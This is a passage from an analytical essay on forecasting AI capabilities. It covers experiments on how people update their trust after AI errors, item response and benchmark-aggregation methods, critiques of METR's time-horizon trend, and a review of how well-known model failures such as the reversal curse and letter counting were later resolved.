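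Participants instead expected ChatGPT to do worse on harder questions, putting its chance of success at about 90% on the easiest and 65% on the hardest. Each participant then estimated its chance of answering one very hard question correctly, saw how it had done on a different question, and revised the estimate. Some saw it fail a question that about 9% of people miss, and others saw it fail one that 77% miss.

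Failures on easy questions lowered people's belief more than failures on hard ones. The fitted effect was 0.076 percentage points of belief for each point of human difficulty, or about 5 points across the 68-point gap between the two groups of questions. The 95% interval runs from about 1 to 9 points. For somebody who would otherwise have said 65%, dropping to 60% changes the odds by a factor of 1.24. This distortion is real but small compared with the ratio of 3.5 for failing a task chosen in advance.

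Successes had a larger effect. By the same calculation, seeing ChatGPT solve a hard question raised belief by about 13 points more than seeing it solve an easy one. Raux says in MIT IDE's *New Research Highlights the Psychology, Policy of AI and Algorithms* (2025) that people "overreact to both hard successes and easy mistakes". So a forecaster who is very impressed when an AI proves a famous theorem may be making the same error as one who is appalled when an AI makes a simple counting mistake.

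Another experiment tested whether the error goes away with experience. Participants decided 60 times whether to give a mathematics question to a human or an AI, and saw each time whether their choice had succeeded. The AI got 66% right on both easy and hard questions, while humans got 78% right on easy ones and 23% on hard ones, so the best policy was to use the AI only for hard questions. When the AI was introduced as "Morgan", with a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if typed, 34% of participants ended up choosing it for both kinds, compared with 15% when it was called a black box. This comparison involved only 117 people. In an earlier sample of 309, fewer participants chose the AI for both kinds when it was called a black box, but no more of them settled on the best policy, apparently because many had misjudged which questions people find hard.

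### Equally useless answers from a parenting chatbot

Dreyfuss and Raux also ran a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot on the website ParentData.org. Dewey matches a parent's question to a library of answers that people have checked, so its typical mistake is a good answer to the wrong question. The researchers looked for pairs of real conversations in which users had asked the same thing and received equally useless answers, but one answer reflected a more forgivable misunderstanding than the other. For example, if a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, advice on where to install the seat is as useless as advice on the best brand of baby food, but only the baby food answer makes the chatbot look foolish.

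The 905 participants, who were parents or hoped to be, each read three useful answers followed by two useless ones. Their estimate of the chatbot's accuracy fell 80% further if the useless answers were foolish rather than forgivable, and their trust fell 75% further. Afterwards, 39% of the group that saw foolish mistakes chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the group that saw forgivable ones. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of the first group (about 6 people) and 3.3% of the second (about 15) used the chatbot. Because these numbers are so small, the evidence for a difference in use is much weaker than the evidence for a difference in trust.

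This is probably the experiment that most resembles a failure spreading online. If a foolish error lowers trust more than a sensible error that is equally useless, readers will tend to give too much weight to collections of absurd failures, such as Humanity's First Exam, even apart from the problem of selection.

### A test with money at stake

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, expected to find the same effect but mostly did not. In their preregistered experiment, 577 US adults watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams, each with three to seven connected boxes. The researchers made the tool fail one, three or five times, on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use it on new diagrams, with a 50-cent reward for each success. The bidding rules gave them a reason to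 bid exactly what they thought the chance was worth.

Bids fell as the tool made more errors, averaging 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. The difficulty of the diagrams it failed on made little difference. Bids averaged 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 after errors on hard ones, but the difference was about 1 cent before rounding and was not statistically significant.

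The two studies may conflict less than they appear to. A drop of 5 percentage points in the chance of winning 50 cents is worth about 2.6 cents. Anthis and colleagues planned a sample large enough to reliably detect a difference of about 5 cents. A rough 95% interval around their result runs from 1 cent in the unexpected direction to 3 cents in the expected one, which includes an effect as large as the one in the mathematics experiment.

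Bids also responded weakly to the number of failures. If the tool kept its error rate, a chance to use it was worth 45 cents after one failure in ten and 25 cents after five, but bids differed by 6 cents instead of 20. (Participants had to write their own prompts, so they may have doubted themselves as well as the tool.) If bids responded as weakly to the kind of error, a 2.6-cent difference in value would change them by less than 1 cent, which is about what the experiment found.

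The designs differ in other ways that could matter:

- **Amount of evidence.** The mathematics participants saw one result and had to guess what it implied. The diagram participants saw ten and then a summary with the error rate, so they had less need to infer anything from difficulty.
- **Clarity of the pattern.** The tool failed on all the simplest diagrams or all the most complex ones, and participants saw the diagrams roughly in order of difficulty. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may tolerate a strange pattern of errors if they can learn it. A calculator is nothing like a person, but everybody knows what it can do.
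- **Range of difficulty.** A diagram with seven boxes takes longer to draw than one with three, but few adults would find it impossible. The mathematics questions ranged from ones that almost everybody could answer to ones that most people got wrong.
- **What the researchers measured.** In a questionnaire given before and after the task, errors on easy diagrams did lower people's expectations of AI significantly more. Projection may change what people believe without changing what they will pay. The parents' choice of links suggests that it sometimes changes behaviour too.

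Familiarity with AI may also matter. Among people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI, those who saw five easy failures bid significantly less than those who saw five hard ones. People who follow AI more regularly showed no such difference, perhaps because they have learned to expect odd failures. This analysis was exploratory, so the result needs a fresh test.

### Slow updating, and failures that spread to other subjects

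People can overreact to one kind of failure and still underreact to evidence in general. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people work with a simulated assistant scripted to be right on 30% of grammar tasks, 60% of travel-planning tasks and 90% of questions about pictures. After each answer, participants learned whether it was right and estimated the assistant's chance of getting the next one right.

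To compare these estimates with Bayes' rule, the researchers needed to know how firmly each participant held their initial belief. They asked what the participant would think after one correct answer and after one wrong one. From the replies they worked out n₀, the number of earlier observations that the initial belief was worth. The rule then gives the change after answer number t:

change in belief = (outcome − previous belief) / (n₀ + t)

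The outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Someone who starts at 60% with an n₀ of 4 should drop by 0.6 / 5, or 12 percentage points, if the first answer is wrong. Participants moved on average 52% as far as the rule required, which would be about 6 points in this example. Since the standard came from their own replies, they moved less than they had said they would. Some of the shortfall may be a statistical artefact, because noise in those replies would also lower the measured rate.

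Beliefs also carried over from one task to the next. A participant whose estimate was 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as irrational because the tasks were unrelated. That seems too strict, since the assistant was the same each time and a user could reasonably expect its abilities to be somewhat related.

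But people do seem to expect too close a relation. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) asked 203 online workers to answer trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics, and to estimate a partner's scores. The partner was either another person or an AI system chosen to score about the same. The researchers fitted an item response model to the estimates to infer how able participants thought their partner was in each subject. Participants distinguished between subjects, but they believed that an AI's abilities were far more correlated across subjects than a person's. The actual correlations were similar for both.

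After one round of feedback on a weak AI partner, participants lowered their estimates in all four subjects, including mathematics and video games, where their first estimates had already been too low on average. Someone does much the same thing when they read that a model can't count mugs and conclude that it must also be worse at law than they had thought.

### From users to forecasters

Participants in all these experiments judged a system that stayed the same. They estimated its accuracy, bid for its help or decided whether to rely on its next answer, but nobody asked them how its successor would perform. Someone could rightly think less of ChatGPT after it failed an easy task without changing their forecast for next year's model, and these experiments would not show that. The participants were also members of the public, mostly recruited through online panels for small sums. Expert forecasters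 may react differently, though that would not by itself make their forecasts accurate.

A biased reaction to a failure doesn't prove that the failure is uninformative. Dreyfuss and Raux used a set of questions on which ChatGPT's errors were unrelated to how hard people find the questions. When a model's errors do follow human difficulty, failing an easy task is a worse sign than failing a hard one. Dreyfuss and Raux also decline to call projection a mistake. A user who knows little about a system may learn faster by assuming that it resembles a person than by learning about each task separately. So showing that a sceptic has cited the kind of failure people find shocking doesn't rebut the sceptic, because that kind of failure may also persist.

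For some forecasts, forecasters also have to predict how the public will react. Dreyfuss and Raux extended their model to a technology that improves over time and found that projection first delays adoption and then leads people to use AI even for tasks that humans do better. An absurd failure that barely changes a forecast of benchmark scores could therefore justify a larger change to a forecast of how many people will use AI next year.

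## How predictable benchmark totals and single tasks are

Researchers can forecast a benchmark total much better than any single task in it, mostly because errors on individual tasks tend to cancel when added together. Suppose a forecaster predicts a model's score on each of 100 tasks and typically misses by 20 percentage points, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. If the errors are independent, the forecast of the average typically misses by only 20/√100, or 2 points.

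Forecast errors on different tasks are rarely independent, since a model that beats expectations on one task tends to beat them on others. If the typical error on each task is 20 points and any two errors have a correlation of 0.1, the typical error of the average over 100 tasks is 20 × √(0.1 + 0.9/100), or 6.6 points. With a million tasks, it would still be 6.3. Averaging removes what is specific to each task and leaves what the tasks have in common. A forecast of general progress is about the common part, while a failure on one task may come from either.

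### Forecasts tested on past models

Some of the first evidence came from BIG-bench, a collection of tasks that ranges from arithmetic to naming a film from a row of emoji. In *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024), David Owen tried to predict models' BIG-bench scores from the computing power used to train them. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), who later compared forecasting methods, summarize his result as showing that aggregate performance was predictable but performance on individual tasks was not.

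Scores on individual tasks look far more predictable when the problem is the easier one of filling in missing results from known ones. In *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* (2023), Ye, Fu and colleagues gathered 56,143 BIG-bench results from 51 models in six families. They trained a small neural network to predict a score from the model's family and size, the task, and the number of worked examples in the prompt. When they hid a random part of the results, the network's typical error was under 5 points and it explained more than 95% of the variation in scores. When they hid every result of some families on some tasks, it explained 86%.

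But filling gaps in a table is easier than forecasting. The network's training data included other models' results on each hidden task and each hidden family's results on other tasks, whereas a forecaster has to predict the performance of models that don't exist yet. The network's predictions were less accurate for larger models. It also tended to overestimate performance, and in several cases it predicted a sudden improvement that did not occur.

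The same data show that hard tasks can be a poor guide to the rest, and that choosing diverse tasks helps more than choosing difficult ones. Ye and colleagues tested how well a new model's results on a few tasks would predict its results on all the others. Sixteen tasks drawn at random did as well as BIG-bench Hard, a popular subset of 24 tasks that earlier models did poorly on, and so did eight tasks chosen by a computer search.

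Performance on a single task can get worse as models get larger. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest launched in 2022, collected tasks that showed this pattern. On several of them, even larger models later did better again, so extrapolating the decline would have predicted the wrong direction.

Totals are predictable largely because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Yangjun Ruan and colleagues found in 2024 that one number per model, the first principal component (the weighted sum of scores that best separates the models), accounts for about 80% of the variation across benchmarks. Pimpale and colleagues tested whether this number helps with forecasting. They predicted a model's benchmark scores from its release date or training compute, either directly or by first predicting its principal component or its Elo rating, which rises when people prefer its answers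 to those of other models. They evaluated each method on 38 models and six benchmarks by fitting it to older models and checking its predictions against the best of the newer ones.

| Method | Typical error starting from release date | Typical error starting from training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to the benchmark score | 12.5 points | 11.9 points |
| Through the Elo rating | 9.5 points | 19.7 points |
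| Through the principal component | 8.2 points | 10.5 points |

Using a measure of general ability as an intermediate step helped in three cases out of four. An error of 8 points is small enough for a useful forecast of a total. But some of these tests covered as little as two months, so they don't show much about forecasts of several years. Pimpale and colleagues' forecasts for harder benchmarks were correspondingly vague. For RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems, their 95% interval for when AI would match experts ran from August 2025 to May 2033.

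Elicitation can matter more than any of these errors. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, when run with simple software. The best public system known to use the same model scored 62.2%. A forecaster who is right about the model but doesn't specify the software could be off by about 29 points.

### Predicting a single task

To predict one task, a forecaster needs to know how hard it is as well as how able the model is. An item response model, a tool that psychologists developed for exams, puts both on the same scale:

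P(success) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the system's ability and b is the task's difficulty. The *discrimination*, a, determines how sharply the task separates strong systems from weak ones, and σ is the logistic function that also appears in the time horizon calculation. When θ equals b, the chance of success is 50%. A system one unit above the task's difficulty succeeds 73% of the time if a is 1 and 88% of the time if a is 2. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, every task has the same discrimination.

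*CWE-bench* (2026) fitted a Rasch model to eleven AI agents that each attempted 250 computer security tasks four times. The top group, which includes Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, had a 77% chance of solving the task of median difficulty. The middle group had a 61% chance and the lowest group 42%. Even the strongest agent should fail 66 of the tasks more than half the time. Forecasters can use a fit like this to judge how surprising it is when a leading agent fails a particular security task. For example, an agent in the top group should fail the median task about one time in four.

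Failing an easy task lowers the estimate of a system's ability more than failing a hard one, as it does for human students. Suppose a system's ability is either 1 or 2, and every task has a discrimination of 1. On an easy task of difficulty −2, the weaker system fails 4.7% of the time and the stronger one 1.8%, so a failure is 2.6 times as likely if the system's ability is 1. On a hard task of difficulty 3, they fail 88% and 73% of the time, so a failure is only 1.2 times as likely if its ability is 1.

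A success is stronger evidence on the hard task. Passing it favours the stronger system by 2.3 to 1, compared with just 1.03 to 1 for the easy task. On both tasks, changing a success into a failure shifts the odds by the same factor, about 2.7. So once a system has attempted every task on a test, the Rasch estimate of its ability depends only on how many it solved. A system that fails one very easy task and solves one very hard task gets the same estimate as a system that does the opposite. If many systems fail easy tasks while solving hard ones, a single ability doesn't describe them well, and the forecaster needs to estimate a separate ability for, say, vision.

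One failure matters less on a longer test. If half the tasks on a test have difficulty −2 and half have difficulty 2, a system that solves 60 of 100 has an estimated ability of 0.91, which implies a 71% chance of solving a task of difficulty 0. If it solves 59, the estimate drops to 0.83 and the chance to 70%. On a ten-task test with the same split, solving five tasks instead of six lowers the estimate from 0.91 to 0 and the chance from 71% to 50%. When tasks differ in discrimination, a failure counts in proportion to the discrimination of the failed task.

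Eight failures by an AI system on one task are weaker evidence about its ability than one failure on each of eight tasks, because repeated runs on the same task tend to give the same result. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyses METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. If a system's runs on the same task were independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would be all successes or all failures, but 83% were.

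An item response model can also help a forecaster choose a task in advance, by estimating how likely agents are to fail it if progress stays on trend and if it stalls. Suppose the ability of the best agents rises by 1.5 units a year on trend and not at all in a stall. Next year they would have a 94% chance of solving the median security task on trend and a 77% chance in a stall, so a failure would be about 3.7 times as likely in a stall. If they solve a task only 20% of the time today, they would fail it 47% of the time on trend and 80% in a stall, a ratio of 1.7. A failure is therefore more informative on a task that next year's agents should solve easily on trend than on one that may still be too hard for them.

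It is less clear how far to trust such probabilities. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) fitted a Rasch model to a large set of agent results and checked it on the same results. For a randomly chosen success and failure, the model gave the success the higher probability 93.7% of the time. The model therefore describes the data well, but this check doesn't test its predictions for new tasks. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) tested such predictions in *Agent Psychometrics*. They estimated the difficulty of coding tasks that no agent had yet attempted, using each task's description, its tests, the reference solution and the state of the code. They also split an agent's ability into one part for the language model and one for the software around it. On all four benchmarks, their predictions for new tasks beat a simple baseline, each agent's average success rate.

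The method of Ge and colleagues only works for language models in its training data, so it can't by itself forecast how next year's models will perform. A forecaster could estimate next year's ability from an aggregate trend and a task's difficulty from the task's features, but the forecast would then include the errors of both estimates.

### Why a score near zero says little about speed

In the item response formula, a(θ − b) is the *log-odds* of success, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the success rate. A given increase in ability always adds the same amount to the log-odds on a given task, but it raises the success rate most around 50% and very little near 0% or 100%.

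A rise from 2% to 4% is as large as a rise from 10% to 12% in percentage points, but more than three times as large in log-odds, where it is close to a rise from 10% to 20%.

| Rise in success rate | Rise in log-odds | Success rate per step, if the task has ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| 2% to 4% | 0.71 | 67.6% to 72.5% |
| 10% to 20% | 0.81 | 79.4% to 85.1% |
| 10% to 12% | 0.20 | 79.4% to 80.9% |

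The last column gives a reason to take the log-odds seriously. If a system has to get ten steps right in a row, its overall success rate is the tenth power of its success rate per step. Going from 2% to 4% overall then requires raising the per-step rate by about 5 percentage points, and going from 10% to 20% requires about 6. Going from 10% to 12% requires only 1.5.

Suppose a system starts at 0.5% and its log-odds rise by 1.5 every year. Its scores after each of the next five years would be about 2%, 9%, 31%, 67% and 90%. It gains less than 2 points in the first year, which a critic could fairly call almost no progress, and 36 points in the fourth, even though the underlying pace is the same in both years.

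A score of exactly zero is even less informative. If a model solves none of 100 tasks, its true success rate could be as high as 3% or as low as one in a million. If the log-odds of success rise by 1.5 a year, a model at 3% would reach 50% in 2.3 years and a model at 0.03% in 5.4 years, yet both would now score zero or close to it. Very low scores, such as the first ones on ARC-AGI-3, show that the tasks were beyond the models at the time, but not how long they will remain so. To estimate that, a forecaster needs at least two scores clearly above zero, or a finer measure such as the share of steps each model completes.

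### How the Epoch Capabilities Index combines benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index applies the same formula to whole benchmarks, treating each as if it were a single question. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method:

score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

C_m is the capability of the model, D_b the difficulty of the benchmark and α_b its discrimination. A computer searches for the values of all three that best reproduce the known scores. Suppose one model scores 88% on a benchmark with a discrimination of 1, and another scores 27%. The first model's capability is then 2 units above the benchmark's difficulty and the second's is 1 unit below, so they are 3 units apart. Few models are tested on every benchmark, but those tested on several put these benchmarks on a common scale, so the index can compare a model from 2023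 with one from 2026 even if no single test suits both.

The zero and unit of Epoch's index are arbitrary. GPT-5 scored 2.7 on an early version and scores 150 now, because Epoch changed how it sets the scale. A score of 150 therefore doesn't mean 50% more capability than a score of 100.

A single failure barely changes such an index. Suppose a model scores 50% on a benchmark of 500 questions and then gets one more wrong. Its score falls by 0.2 percentage points, which lowers its estimated capability on that benchmark by 0.008 units. If 20 similar benchmarks have equal weight, the overall estimate falls by 0.0004.

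Failing a whole class of tasks can matter, but how much depends on the choice of benchmarks. Ho and colleagues used average scores because results on individual questions were often unavailable. They point out that, as a side effect, splitting one benchmark into two of similar difficulty doubles the weight of its questions. If testers had published twice as many visual benchmarks, visual failures would weigh more heavily in the index, even with the same models.

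The units also depend on the logistic curve. In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Gregory Lewis notes that a straight line clipped at 0% and 100% fits the benchmark data just as well, with an R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.868 against 0.864 for the logistic curve. On that straight line, a rise from 2% to 4% is the same size as a rise from 10% to 12%. Scores near zero are too noisy to show which curve is right. Chess offers some support for the logistic curve, since chess ratings switched to it when it more accurately predicted upsets by much weaker players. The argument from multi-step tasks doesn't depend on the choice of curve, but it only applies to tasks with many steps.

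### How sound the trends are

A trend can fit past data well and still forecast badly. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) therefore judged eight curves by how well they predicted data they hadn't been fitted to. The researchers fitted each curve to the earliest results, measured its error over the following six months, added one more result and repeated the process. They did this for four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon, a mathematics index and WeirdML V2, a test of unusual machine learning problems.

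Progress had accelerated on the first three. Two straight lines described it best, one for reasoning models and one for the others. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch AI didn't settle on a precise growth rate. Progress on WeirdML V2 didn't accelerate, and a single straight line predicted it best.

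Epoch AI suggests that WeirdML V2 may differ because it allows only five attempts at working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't focused on. Its data also cover only about a year before reasoning models, so a modest acceleration would be hard to detect. The three measures on which progress sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers and companies can train models on the tasks directly. If that explains the speed-up, it is weaker evidence about progress on tasks that computers can't check, and a failure on one of those should surprise a forecaster less.

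Lewis suggests instead that the tests changed when the models did. Many benchmarks published from 2024 on test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, and they separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older benchmarks do. Steady progress could then look like acceleration, because the index had shifted towards what reasoning models are good at. METR's tasks also change in kind, from very short software actions to longer projects, and the time horizon starts to grow faster at about that point. WeirdML V2, a single test without such a change, shows no acceleration. Lewis calls this case far from conclusive, since the same pattern would appear if progress had really sped up. The dispute may hardly matter for forecasting next year's index, since the distortion would probably persist, but it matters a great deal for forecasting what models will be able to do outside the tests.

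Changing a test partway through a trend also makes scores harder to compare. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) treats every score as the combined result of the model, the benchmark version, the prompts and tools, the computing budget and the scoring procedure. To connect two versions of a benchmark, researchers need results that link them, such as the same models' scores on both. In January 2026 METR added 73 tasks to its suite, removed 15 and updated 53, so more than half of the present 228 are new or altered. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

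The time horizon has had the closest scrutiny. METR assumes that the difficulty of a task for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time people need for it. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line with a *spline*, a flexible curve, and found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and those that take 30. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their estimates predicted unseen groups of tasks better than the straight line did on all twelve measures.

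The correction mostly affects models from around the time of GPT-4, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The methods nearly agree for the strongest models, and Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. But they warn that nobody knows whether difficulty will keep rising in the same way for tasks longer than the current ones, which take people up to 30 hours. They also cite studies in which the time a task takes people poorly predicted AI success, on video understanding and on a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

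In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) looked instead at errors in the human times. METR treats each time as exact, although some come from only a few people and others are estimates. When ErnestScribbler allowed for this uncertainty, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Counting failed human attempts, however, raised the horizons themselves by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, but this possibility remains untested.

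The past growth rate is fairly robust as long as the definition of the horizon stays the same. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* instead defines the horizon as the longest task on which a model is more reliable than METR's human testers. This horizon doubles every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. Future growth is much less certain than past growth. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) fitted four reasonable curves that matched the past data equally well but gave very different forecasts.

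The most recent points on the trend are the least certain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval spans 3.6 doublings, or well over a year of progress at a doubling time of 131 days. A forecaster can't tell from one such estimate whether a new model is ahead of the trend or behind it.

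Under METR's fit, a few surprising failures on easy tasks can slightly raise a model's time horizon, the best-known measure of AI progress. This happens because each model has its own slope, which has to fit both the short tasks and the long ones. Lewis reports that if the data are edited so that Opus 4.6 succeeds at all the short tasks it failed, its 50% horizon falls by about 25%. Without those failures, the curve becomes steeper and crosses 50% sooner. METR (2026) acknowledges a similar effect, in which doing better on tasks that a model usually fails can lower its 80% horizon. Using the same slope for every model, which METR has not yet adopted, should largely remove the problem, and Nguyen and Fithian found that it also predicts better.

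### Does any capability scale have equal intervals?

Lewis's main objection concerns the measurement scale, which is a more basic problem than the choice of curve. Saying that AI is accelerating or stalling requires a scale on which one more unit always means the same amount of extra capability. Lewis argues that AI capability, unlike temperature, has no such scale. If one student gets 6 out of 10 in a mathematics test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at mathematics but isn't 50% better.

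In the figures Lewis uses, Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to the time horizon, that single update would be a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Taking the logarithm of the horizon avoids this absurd result and turns the exponential curve into a nearly straight line. Lewis finds that the logarithm rises almost in step with the plain share of METR's tasks that a model solves, with each doubling of the horizon worth about 6 percentage points. The steep curve of time horizons and the gentle line of the Epoch index therefore show roughly the same trend on different scales.

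Lewis suggests that the exponential growth in the length of tasks AI can do may come as much from how long people take as from AI itself. The time someone needs for a task grows very quickly as the task gets harder for them. A child may take minutes over a multiplication that an adult knows by heart, but few would call the adult hundreds of times more capable. If human times grow this way, steady improvement in AI will appear as exponential growth in task length. But employers pay for work by the hour, so task length may still be the right unit for some economic forecasts.

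This objection doesn't affect the order of the models. If one model beats another on a wide range of tests, it is probably better, whatever the scale. Some comparisons of gaps also hold, if the difference is large enough to show up on any sensible scale. But the objection does undermine claims about the exact shape of progress, whether they come from optimists or sceptics. Someone who sees a slowdown because an index gained 8 points last year and 5 this year is assuming that every point represents the same amount of progress.

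The problem mostly doesn't affect forecasts of concrete events. Changing the scale doesn't change the date on which the best model first passes 90% on a named benchmark, or first completes a given task. It does change which trend looks straight, and so what a forecaster will extrapolate. But forecasters can compare the candidate trends by their errors in hindcasts, as Epoch AI did, without assuming that a point on the scale always represents the same amount of capability.

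## What happened to well-known failures when newer models were tested

Most of the well-known failures of AI systems have disappeared, at least in their original form, within a few months to seven years. For a forecaster, the reason matters more than the speed. A failure's disappearance supports the aggregate trend if models became more capable in general, but it is much weaker evidence about other tasks if a company trained on the published examples or someone gave the model a tool.

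| Failure | First reported | Later result | Time between | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd schemas (what a pronoun refers to) | 2012 | 90% correct in 2019 | 7 years | Targeted training, then general progress |
| GPT-3's commonsense errors | August 2020 | A newer GPT-3 got most of a retested sample right, June 2022 | 22 months | Mostly general progress |
| Images that combine several details | June 2022 | GPT-4o drew the required scenes, 2025 | About 3 years | General progress |
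| Reversal curse | September 2023 | Reversed training text greatly reduced it, March 2024 | 6 months | Targeted training |
| Letters in "strawberry" | Mid-2024 | Reasoning models got it right, September 2024 | A few months | Longer reasoning and tools |
| Long Tower of Hanoi puzzles | June 2025 | Over a million correct moves, November 2025 | 5 months | Tools |
| Analogue clocks | September 2025 | About half correct, spring 2026 | 7 months | Not fixed |
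| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | 87.5%, December 2024 | 5 years | A new general method, some targeted training |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 92.5%, July 2026 | 16 months | General progress, probably targeted training |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 81.2% (standard set-up) and 100% (adapted), November 2026 | 8 months | General progress and a better set-up |

The ten failures in the table are far from a random sample, so they don't show that nine in ten failures get fixed. A famous failure embarrasses companies, which gives them a reason to fix it. People are also more likely to write about a retest when the result is a striking reversal. No complete register tracks published failures through each new model, and surveys like the one by Song, Han and Goodman sort failures by kind rather than tracking them across models.

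The times in the table seem to shrink from years to months partly because a failure first reported in 2025 can appear as fixed in 2026 only if the fix was quick. Failures from 2025 that will last until 2030 have no fix date yet, and most of them are probably too obscure for anybody to have retested.

### Common sense, pronouns and pictures

In August 2020 the psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published *GPT-3, Bloviator*, an attack on OpenAI's new language model. In one test, somebody absent-mindedly pours a little grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued the story by saying that the drinker was dead. Marcus and Davis concluded that the model wrote fluently but had no reliable grasp of the world. Of their 157 tests, they counted 71 as successes, 70 as failures and 16 as flawed. The article printed a handful of the failures,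 and a reader who saw only those would not have known that GPT-3 passed nearly half the tests.

The blogger Scott Alexander tried some of the prompts again in June 2022 on a newer version of GPT-3, which got most of them right. He attributed this largely to scale, but OpenAI had also trained the newer version to follow instructions, so size was not the only change. Marcus correctly replied that new errors of the same kind were still easy to find, and he argued that fixing particular examples therefore doesn't remove the underlying problem. It would be more useful for forecasting to know whether such errors had become harder to find, but neither Alexander nor Marcus had measured this.

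Winograd schemas stayed difficult for longer. Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern proposed them in 2012 as an alternative to the Turing test, and thought a machine could hardly answer them well without something we would call thinking. In a typical schema, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because it is too big, and the machine must say what is too big. Changing "big" to "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. The best entry in a 2016 contest got 58% right.

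By 2019 a language model had reached 90% on the Winograd Schema Challenge, after its developers trained it on thousands of similar problems from WinoGrande. Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues built that set of about 44,000 problems because they suspected that many of the original schemas contained giveaways. For example, a model can work out who "they" are in "Lions eat zebras because they are predators" without reasoning if it has learned that "lion" and "predator" go together. On WinoGrande, the best models of 2019 scored between 59% and 79%, compared with 94% for people. In 2023 GPT-4 scored 87.5% with only five worked examples in the prompt. So targeted training beat the original test first, and general progress then closed much of the gap on the harder one. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), which Davis and Morgenstern co-wrote, accepted that models had beaten the test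 but not that they had acquired common sense.

Alexander's bet on image composition is the only one of these three cases where two people agreed on terms beforehand. In June 2022, image generators tended to mix up details. If a prompt asked for a woman and a raven with a key in its mouth, they might put the key in the woman's hand. Alexander and a reader called Vitor, who doubted that this would improve soon, bet $100 on five such prompts. Alexander would win if, by June 2025, a model could get every detail right on at least three of them, with ten tries at each.

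Three months later he declared victory based on images from Google's Imagen, which drew robots because Google didn't allow it to draw people. Readers disputed whether the images matched the prompts, and he withdrew the claim. GPT-4o met the terms in 2025. A forecaster who believed the first announcement would have dated the fix more than two years too early, even though the prompts, the number of tries and the pass mark were all in writing. As far as anyone outside OpenAI can tell, the fix still came from general progress, since GPT-4o also followed complicated prompts that had nothing to do with ravens.

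### Training aimed at the failure

In September 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues described the reversal curse, in which a model that has learned "A is B" often can't answer a question that requires "B is A". GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent, such as Tom Cruise's mother, 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity child when given the parent 33% of the time. To rule out that the internet just mentions one direction more often, the researchers also trained models on invented facts, such as the name of a fictitious composer and his work. The models learned the facts in the direction they were trained on and did no better than chance in the other. The researchers took this as a basic failure to generalise from training, but noted that models easily reverse a fact given in the prompt.

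Six months later Olga Golovneva and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by also training models on text with the word order reversed. They designed this fix for this particular failure, and it did not change ordinary training. A fair retest of a 2026 model would need newly invented facts, because the original paper made its example of Tom Cruise's mother so well known that training data now includes the fact many times in both directions.

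Letter counting followed the same pattern. In mid-2024 people discovered that leading chatbots said "strawberry" had two r's, and many took it as proof that the models couldn't reason. The immediate cause was that language models process text in chunks called tokens, usually several letters long, so they don't get the separate letters unless they spell the word out. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model with the code name Strawberry, got the word right in September 2024. But in August 2025 the sociologist Kieran Healy found that GPT-5 kept saying there were three b's in "blueberry".

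The failure on one more word showed that the fix was incomplete. It didn't show that the models had made no progress, because GPT-5 could route a question to a quick mode or a slower reasoning mode, and the quick mode was more likely to miscount. A model that can run code can count the letters in any word with one line.

### The dispute over Apple's long puzzles

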